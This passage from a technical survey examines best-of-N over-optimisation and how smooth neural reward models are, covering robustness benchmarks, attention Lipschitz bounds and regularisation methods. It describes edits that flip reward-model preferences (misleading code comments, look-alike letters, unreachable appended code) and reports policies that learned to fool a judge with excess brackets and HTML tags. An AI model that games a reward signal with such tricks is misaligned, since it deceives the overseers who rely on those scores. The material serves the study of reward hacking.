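The second step provides a guess about which high-scoring answers are good, which the size of the region cannot do. The next table gives accuracy in per cent with a budget of 8,192 drafts, first without the rule and then with it. The third column covers only the problems on which Yano and colleagues found over-optimisation, and the fourth gives accuracy on those problems after 32 drafts.

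| Reward model | All problems | Over-optimised problems | The same problems at N = 32 | Drafts saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3, 37.3 | 3.7, 7.9 | 15.8 | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5, 37.6 | 17.9, 20.0 | 25.2 | 21% |
| Skywork 8B | 39.5, 39.4 | 4.9, 8.6 | 15.7 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RB2 | 34.3, 35.0 | 5.7, 11.6 | 19.0 | 32% |

The rule saves between a fifth and a third of the drafts and barely reduces overall accuracy. But it prevents only part of the damage on the over-optimised problems, where always stopping at 32 drafts would have worked much better. Stopping at 32 on every problem would have reduced overall accuracy to between 31% and 34%, because most other problems benefit from more drafts.

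The assumption in the second step fails for the 11% of combinations in which incorrect answers have the higher average score. In most of these, the rule never triggers, because the curve with the lower mean is also the narrower one. In 1.4% of all combinations, the rule can stop just before accuracy would have recovered. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 reduces this to 0.4%, but it also lowers, from 71% to 57%, the share of combinations in which stopping could help. The rule can also stop while accuracy is still rising. Yano and colleagues did not design it for scores that do not form two roughly Gaussian groups.

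Gaussian theory predicts that best-of-N must eventually fail in the 71% of combinations where incorrect answers have a lower mean score but a wider spread. Yet overall accuracy was still rising at N = 8,192 for all four reward models in the table. In many cases the crossover may lie at a larger N. Skewness probably also contributes. On GSM8K, for example, incorrect answers had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones with all six reward models. Low scores increase the variance, but best-of-N never selects them, so a Gaussian with the same variance overestimates the chance that an incorrect answer gets the top score.

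### What a fixed pool cannot show

If none of the 256 answers sampled for a problem is a high-scoring fault, the probability of sampling such a fault could still be up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a best-of-1,000 sample would almost certainly include one. Pooling the answers from 500 problems lowers this upper limit to about 0.002%, but only if the fault is equally common on all of them.

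In simulations by Gui and colleagues, none of the 12 combinations with Student's t errors of 10 or 30 degrees of freedom showed a clear fall by N = 512, although such heavy-tailed errors must eventually cause one.

Results also become unreliable when N approaches the size of the pool. A random draw of 8,192 answers from a pool of 10,000 includes the highest-scoring answer 82% of the time without replacement and 56% of the time with replacement. Measured accuracy on a problem therefore depends largely on whether that one answer is correct. This may explain why accuracy on the over-optimised problems fell abruptly with the Skywork 1.7B model, from 10.3% at N = 4,096 to 3.7% at N = 8,192. If Yano and colleagues identified those problems from the same curves, they partly selected for problems whose top answer happened to be wrong, and a fresh pool of answers might show a smaller fall.

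The limit is tightest for the PPE data, where each pool holds only 32 answers. No failures appeared there outside programming, but pools of this size can't show whether best-of-1,000 would fail on the same tasks.

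## Measurements of how smooth neural reward models are

The bandit theorems and the covering bound assume that similar outputs have similar rewards. With language models, this assumption can fail in four ways:

- There may be no suitable distance between texts.
- The slope of a neural network may have no useful upper limit.
- The true reward may jump between neighbouring texts.
- The proxy reward may jump where the true reward does not.

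Most of the experiments concern jumps in the proxy reward.

### Which texts are neighbours

A Lipschitz constant is defined only relative to a chosen distance. One candidate for text is edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that asks for two animals that live in the ocean. "Dolphin and shark" and "Shark and dolphin" are equally good answers, but they are 14 edits apart. "Dolphin and stork" is a wrong answer, but it is only two edits from "Dolphin and shark".

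Another candidate is embedding distance. A network converts each text into a vector, and the distance between two texts is the distance or angle between their vectors. A good embedding puts the two correct answers close together. But an embedding that captures a text's general topic may also put a correct proof very close to a copy with one wrong digit. Wu and colleagues used an embedding to filter some of their automatic rewrites, keeping only those whose cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.7 (1 means the vectors point the same way). They acknowledge that these rewrites don't always preserve the meaning perfectly.

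A reward model can satisfy the Lipschitz condition in a way that is useless. Under edit distance, any reward between 0 and 1 satisfies it with L = 1, because two different texts are always at least one edit apart. But for any tolerance below 1, the condition doesn't guarantee that any other text is near-optimal, because none lies within that distance of the best output. We could instead define the distance between two texts as the difference between their true rewards. Neighbours would then always be about equally good, but nobody could calculate the distance without already knowing the true reward.

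### How steep a transformer can be

A reward model represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token, so we can ask how fast its score changes as these vectors change. Most reward models are transformers, whose central operation is self-attention. Self-attention applies some linear transformations to the vectors, then replaces each one with a weighted average of all the vectors in the text. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of dot products between vectors.

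*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily large. The argument holds even when each vector is a single number. For example, if three tokens have values −R, 0 and R, the middle token's attention weights are equal, so its output is 0. Increasing the middle token's value slightly shifts its weights towards R, and its output rises at a rate equal to the variance of the three values plus 1/3. This rate is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100.

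Real transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale the vectors before each attention step and so keep them within a fixed range. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proved that the Lipschitz constant of attention on such a range grows no faster than √n, where n is the number of tokens in the text. It also measured the local slope of attention layers in two language models, BERT and GPT-2. The slope grew roughly like n^(1/4) on extracts from real texts and like √n on specially constructed inputs. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 therefore multiplies the slope by about 3 on ordinary text and by 10 on the constructed inputs.

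Later work has tightened these bounds but still needs to limit the inputs. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a local bound that depends on how attention is spread over the tokens. In the worst case this bound grows faster than √n, but it was tighter than earlier bounds on a large image model with 196-token inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, still describes standard self-attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the lack of a global bound matters little in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded.

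A finite Lipschitz constant can still be far too large to use. The simplest way to bound a whole network is to combine the bounds for its layers, mostly by multiplying them. If each of 40 layers could multiply a difference by up to 10, the bound would be 10^40, even if no input reached the worst case in every layer.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to keep this product small during training. Their ordinary transformer with 145 million parameters reached 39.4% accuracy on held-out internet text, while a version with a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21.2%. They had to let the bound rise to 10^264 to match the ordinary model's accuracy.

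In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the network with the 10^264 bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary network. The true Lipschitz constant may therefore be much smaller than the bound, but computing it exactly is computationally hard even for simpler networks. With L = 10^264, the region that the Lipschitz condition guarantees to be near-optimal is far smaller than the gap between any two token vectors, so it contains only the best text. The same is true for any L large enough to make the region smaller than that gap.

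### Jumps in the true reward

A reward model should sometimes be steep. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* gives the example of a prompt that asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and an answer that is wrong only because it has 10 in place of 8.

Suppose we measure distance as the share of characters changed, and one wrong digit reduces the true reward of a 1,000-character proof from 1 to 0. The distance is 0.001, so L must be at least 1,000. The covering bound adds L times the distance to the nearest labelled output. For an unlabelled proof that differs by one character from a labelled one, this term is at least 1, the whole range of the reward, so the label doesn't narrow the possible rewards of the unlabelled proof.

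An embedding that put correct and incorrect proofs far apart would solve this problem, but computing it would amount to checking the proofs. Programs also present the opposite problem. One of the edits in reWordBench renames variables and removes unnecessary spaces, which changes much of the text but not what the program does.

### Scores that change when quality does not

Wu and colleagues tested whether reward models react to irrelevant changes. They took pairs of a better and a worse answer from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and applied 28 kinds of edit that preserve the meaning or at least leave the better answer better. They then measured how often each of ten leading reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, still preferred the better answer. The table gives the accuracy of three of these models before and after editing, in per cent. Random guessing would give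 50%.

| Edit | Skywork-Llama 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 92, 91 | 89, 89 | 93, 92 |
| One wrong letter in 30% of words | 91, 85 | 88, 78 | 92, 89 |
| Paraphrase | 91, 75 | 88, 80 | 92, 82 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90, 59 | 88, 53 | 92, 59 |
| Answer formats swapped (maths) | 95, 73 | 94, 95 | 97, 83 |
| Misleading comments (code) | 93, 22 | 96, 56 | 99, 42 |
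| The other program appended (code) | 93, 15 | 96, 39 | 99, 49 |

In the maths pairs, the correct answer had always appeared in a box and the incorrect one under a heading. Swapping these formats reduced accuracy for two of the three models, so those two had probably learned to associate the box with correctness. The misleading comments marked each line of the correct program "bad" and each line of the incorrect one "good". The appended code came after a final return statement, so it never ran.

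The look-alike letters are the clearest case of a jump. A reader can't tell a Latin "e" from a Cyrillic one, so swapping them moves an answer zero distance under any measure based on what a reader sees. The proxy's ranking still changes, so no finite L is large enough. For other edits, a reversed ranking gives a lower limit on L. If the better answer led by m points and the edit moved each answer by a distance t, the ranking can reverse only if L is at least m/(2t).

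Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much a score changes, because a small change can reverse the ranking of two answers with similar scores, while a large one can leave the ranking intact if the scores were far apart. Wu and colleagues found that some edits changed the raw scores drastically without much effect on accuracy. Some changes in score are also justified. An answer full of typing errors is slightly worse, and a comment that calls working code "bad" makes the program more confusing.

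The models' ranking also depended on the edits. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

### An audit of 26 reward models

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how edits change a reward model's confidence, which is the Bradley–Terry probability it gives to the better answer. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the confidence after the edit from the confidence before it. The effect size is the average of these differences divided by their standard deviation. For example, an average fall of 3 percentage points with a standard deviation of 10 points gives an effect size of 0.3.

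They tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of edit. The table covers their pairs of chat answers. To test for statistical significance, they repeatedly flipped the signs of the differences at random and counted how often the average fall was as large as the one observed.

| Edit | Models with a significant fall | Largest effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: quotation marks and similar emphasis | 2 | 0.31 |
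| Prompt: spaces around punctuation | 3 | 0.25 |
| Prompt: irrelevant username | 12 | 0.51 |
| Prompt: irrelevant web link | 13 | 0.53 |
| Prompt: typing errors | 11 | 0.39 |
| Answer: longer version | 4 | 0.77 |
| Answer: Markdown formatting | 9 | 0.91 |
| Answer: synonyms | 20 | 0.45 |
| Answer: translation | 22 | 0.74 |
| Answer: translation with longer, formatted text | 11 | 0.70 |

Replacing words with synonyms reduced the confidence of most models, which suggests that their scores depend partly on particular words. The effects were much smaller on maths and code than on chat and safety questions. However, the misleading comments in reWordBench show that reward models are not always steady on code.

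Four of the models showed no significant fall under any of the ten edits: Starling-RM-34B, Tulu-2-DPO-13B and two versions of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. However, the newer Skywork version was also one of the ten models in reWordBench, where paraphrasing reduced its accuracy from 83% to 68% and random wrong letters reduced it to 64%.

The two tests used different pairs and edits, and they also measured different things. In the audit, an edit that raises confidence on half the pairs and lowers it equally on the other half has an effect size of zero, however large the changes are. The significance test also detects only falls in confidence. For one model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, Markdown formatting had an effect size of −0.49, which is a considerable rise in confidence but not a problem by the audit's criteria. A rise breaks the Lipschitz condition just as much as a fall does, so a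 model can pass this audit without being smooth.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether the audit predicts the results of training. They chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and used each to train two copies of the same language model, one on ordinary data and one on data with the edits. GPT-5 then compared the two copies. The higher the reward model's risk, the worse the copy trained on edited data did against the other, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Ten models is a small sample, and choosing them from the two ends of the scale tends to exaggerate a correlation. The experiment measured harm from edited training data rather than from too much optimisation pressure.

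### Evidence of smoothness in a language model's own probabilities

Some measurements support the opposite conclusion. In *Entropy-informed Decoding*, Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026) needed a smoothness assumption for a method that decides how many possible next tokens to explore. They assumed that if two contexts lead to similar next-token probabilities, the best continuations from them have similar values. In their main analysis, a continuation's value is the log-likelihood that the language model assigns to it.

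They tested the assumption on 100 prompts from maths, science and programming benchmarks. For each prompt, they generated a continuation, added a little random noise to the prompt's token vectors, and measured how much the next-token probabilities and the continuation's log-likelihood changed. They measured the change in probabilities by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A line fitted to the change in log-likelihood against this distance had a slope of 0.04, and 95% of the individual ratios of log-likelihood change to distance were below about 1.5. At a distance of 0.1, the log-likelihood would therefore typically change by 0.004, and by less than about 0.15 in most cases.

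This is evidence that language models can respond gradually to small changes, but it doesn't contradict the results for reward models. The noise moved the vectors slightly in random directions, usually to positions that don't correspond to any token, whereas a paraphrase replaces whole tokens. A Lipschitz constant also has to bound the steepest case, and 5% of the ratios were above 1.5, almost 40 times the fitted slope. Evans and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail for discontinuous rewards.

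### Training reward models to ignore paraphrases

If excessive steepness causes errors, making a reward model smoother should improve its choices. To test this, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each answer in the training data, then trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between its scores for the original and the paraphrase. A control model treated the paraphrases as additional training examples with the same labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original pairs, then on the edited pairs.

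| Type of pair | Standard training | Extra examples | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6, 78.3 | 93.0, 80.8 | 90.5, 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6, 54.1 | 67.5, 54.6 | 66.4, 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6, 75.3 | 79.8, 72.6 | 78.9, 73.1 |
| Maths and code | 86.6, 65.9 | 85.2, 67.0 | 84.9, 69.1 |

The penalty reduced the accuracy lost to edits in every category, but accuracy on the original pairs also fell. On safety questions, the smoother model was less accurate than the standard-trained model even on the edited pairs. Most of the improvement was on edits other than paraphrases. For difficult chat pairs, paraphrases still reduced accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 6.6 under standard training.

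The smoother model also chose better answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 drafts, a judge preferred the smoother model's choice in up to 59% of cases. In a check on answers of nearly equal length, the figures were 58% and 57% for two sets of prompts. The judge was Llama-3-70B, which had also written the paraphrases for training, so it may have favoured similar wording. The experiment tested only N = 64, so it can't show whether smoothness delays or prevents the fall in true reward at larger N.

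Uniform smoothing would also suppress jumps that should be there, such as the one at the wrong Fibonacci number. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, therefore trained a reward model with two kinds of artificial answer pairs. In one, a language model makes an answer better or worse in a single respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model must prefer the better version. In the other, two answers appear with an unrelated question, and the reward model must treat them as tied. This raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4% and consistently improved best-of-N selection as N increased.

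*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* smooths a reward model's scores within an answer. Under standard training, the scores at tokens before the last one vary erratically. For a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the average squared change from one token to the next was 9.18, which corresponds to a typical jump of about 3 points. Penalising differences between neighbouring scores, and between each score and the final one, reduced this average to 0.06. Accuracy on complete answers went from 92.6% to 92.5%, while accuracy on answers cut off halfway rose from 51.1% to 84.7%. In an answer containing a wrong Fibonacci number, the score of a model trained this way still fell sharply at the error, so the penalties had not removed a justified jump. The improvement on partial answers is weak evidence about smoothness between complete answers, because the standard model had never learned to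 score partial ones.

### Steering training towards flat maxima

Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and modifies how the language model learns from it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that reward models are often wrong at sharp peaks, where a slight change in the output greatly reduces the score. Their method subtracts a penalty from the average proxy reward. The penalty is proportional to the squared length of the average reward's gradient with respect to the language model's weights. This steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the proxy reward.

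The supporting argument assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz. Consider two outputs at most δ apart whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. Their true rewards differ by at most Lδ, so the proxy must exaggerate the difference. Ackermann and colleagues prove that such pairs add at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

to the proxy's average Bradley–Terry penalty, compared with that of the true reward. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and P is the probability that two outputs drawn from the policy form such a pair. If K is 2 and Lδ is 0.5, the proxy gives one output a probability of more than 88% of being preferred, while the true probability is at most 62%. If this happens in a tenth of all pairs, the additional penalty is at least 0.013.

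A separate result links flat maxima to fewer such pairs, but it applies to a policy that chooses points in a continuous space with Gaussian noise. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a distance is "difficult to define for LMs" and suggest using the language model's internal vectors, so that nearby outputs have similar meanings. They also concede that the true reward for a maths problem may be positive only for one exact answer, which would violate the Lipschitz assumption.

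The experiments used small models from the Qwen 2.5 family. The percentages for AlpacaFarm are win rates against reference answers, and those for GSM8K are accuracies after training with either a language-model judge or a program that checks answers.

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
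| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K with judge, 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K with judge, 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K with program, 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K with program, 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, training with the judge reduced the larger model's accuracy on GSM8K from 37.5% to 1.9%. In such runs, models had learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and new HTML tags. The gradient norm increased as this behaviour began, which fits a sharp peak. But the gradient penalty also helped when a program checked the answers, so there was no learned score to fool. Some of its benefit may therefore come from more stable training.

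Ackermann and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, adapted from earlier work, whose reference policy they periodically reset to the latest policy. Between resets, the gradient first grew and later shrank, and as it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs. This links flatness to accuracy within a training run. However, they measured flatness by changing the language model's weights, not by comparing similar texts.

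A reward model can also be wrong at a flat maximum. If it overrates a large group of similar answers, the gradient penalty may favour that group over a narrow peak of good ones. Ackermann and colleagues raise this possibility but did not observe it.

### Reward variance and slow learning

Flatness can also slow gradient-based training if it extends over the policies that training has to cross. Suppose a policy chooses between a good and a bad answer, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the good answer. If the good answer has probability p and scores g higher than the bad one, the average score rises with this parameter at a rate of p(1 − p)g. The rate is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and g = 1. It falls to about 0.001 when p = 0.001 and g = 1, and to 0.00025 when p = 0.5 and g = 0.001.

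In all these cases, the slope is small because the scores of the policy's own outputs have little variance. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this result for reinforcement learning. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to most of the outputs the policy is likely to produce, training is slow, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. A less accurate reward model can therefore make training faster. The variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model can work well for training one language model and poorly for another.

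This result is about a policy that changes step by step. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so making every score difference a thousand times smaller would not change its choice. A rare good answer is a problem for both methods, because best-of-N still needs about 1/p draws to find an answer that has probability p.

### What still holds without smoothness

The next table shows how each failure of the Lipschitz assumption affects the main theoretical results. As before, η is the proxy's largest error on any output.

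| Result | No suitable distance | Very large L | Jumps in true reward | Jumps in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N^(−1/b) law for proxy reward | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Limit of 2η on the loss of true reward | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds, but η may be large |
| Distance-based bounds for searching the proxy | Undefined | Too weak to use | Hold | Hold only without sudden drops near the maximum |
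| Covering bound on η | Undefined | Too weak to use | Lost | Lost |

The N^(−1/b) law requires only a distribution over outputs and a power law for the probability mass near the top. Jumps in the reward can make b change with the tolerance, but they don't affect the argument. We can also still use smoothed regret if we define it with a base distribution instead of bands.

Some bandit theory needs only a weaker form of smoothness. HOO allows the reward to jump between poor options, as long as it does not drop suddenly next to a maximiser. The true reward of a proof violates this condition, since a correct proof has many incorrect neighbours. The one-sided Lipschitz condition would allow such drops, but it needs coordinates with a forward direction.

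Losing the covering bound is the most serious consequence, because it was the only one of these results that gave a guarantee about unlabelled outputs from a limited set of labels. Without smoothness, a low error on every labelled answer does not bound the error on the answer that an optimiser will find.

### Narrow spikes

The Lipschitz condition limits how narrow a peak can be. Suppose that ordinary outputs score at most 0.95 and that one output scores 1. Every point within 0.05/L of that output must score at least 0.95. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate and we draw points uniformly from a unit cube, this region has a mass of (0.1/L)^d in d dimensions, provided it lies inside the cube. In two dimensions, the mass is 0.01 for L = 1 and one in a million for L = 100, so a steep reward model can have a spike that random sampling almost never finds. In ten dimensions, the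 mass is only 10^−10 even for L = 1, so a smooth reward model can have such a spike too.

Suppose the spike has a mass of one in a million, and the ordinary outputs within s of 0.95 have a mass of s^5. About 1.8% of all outputs then score above 0.5, and the spike increases this mass by less than one part in ten thousand. A sample of 1,024 drafts would include an output from the spike only 0.1% of the time, so an estimate of b would usually be the same with or without it. But every output that scores above 0.95 belongs to the spike. Like any region of this mass, the spike has little effect on best-of-N until N approaches a million, and then the highest-scoring draft usually comes from it. Reinforcement learning may start to favour the spike after fewer samples, because once it has sampled an output from the spike, it makes similar ones more likely.

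A spike can be a fault or the only correct answer, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. The experiments with edits show that reward models are steep enough to have spikes, but those experiments used ordinary benchmark answers, not the winners of a long search. A more direct test would be to paraphrase the winner of best-of-N and check whether its score falls further than the scores of typical drafts do when they are paraphrased. If the fall grew with N while people still rated the paraphrase the same as the original, the search would be finding spikes in the proxy reward.
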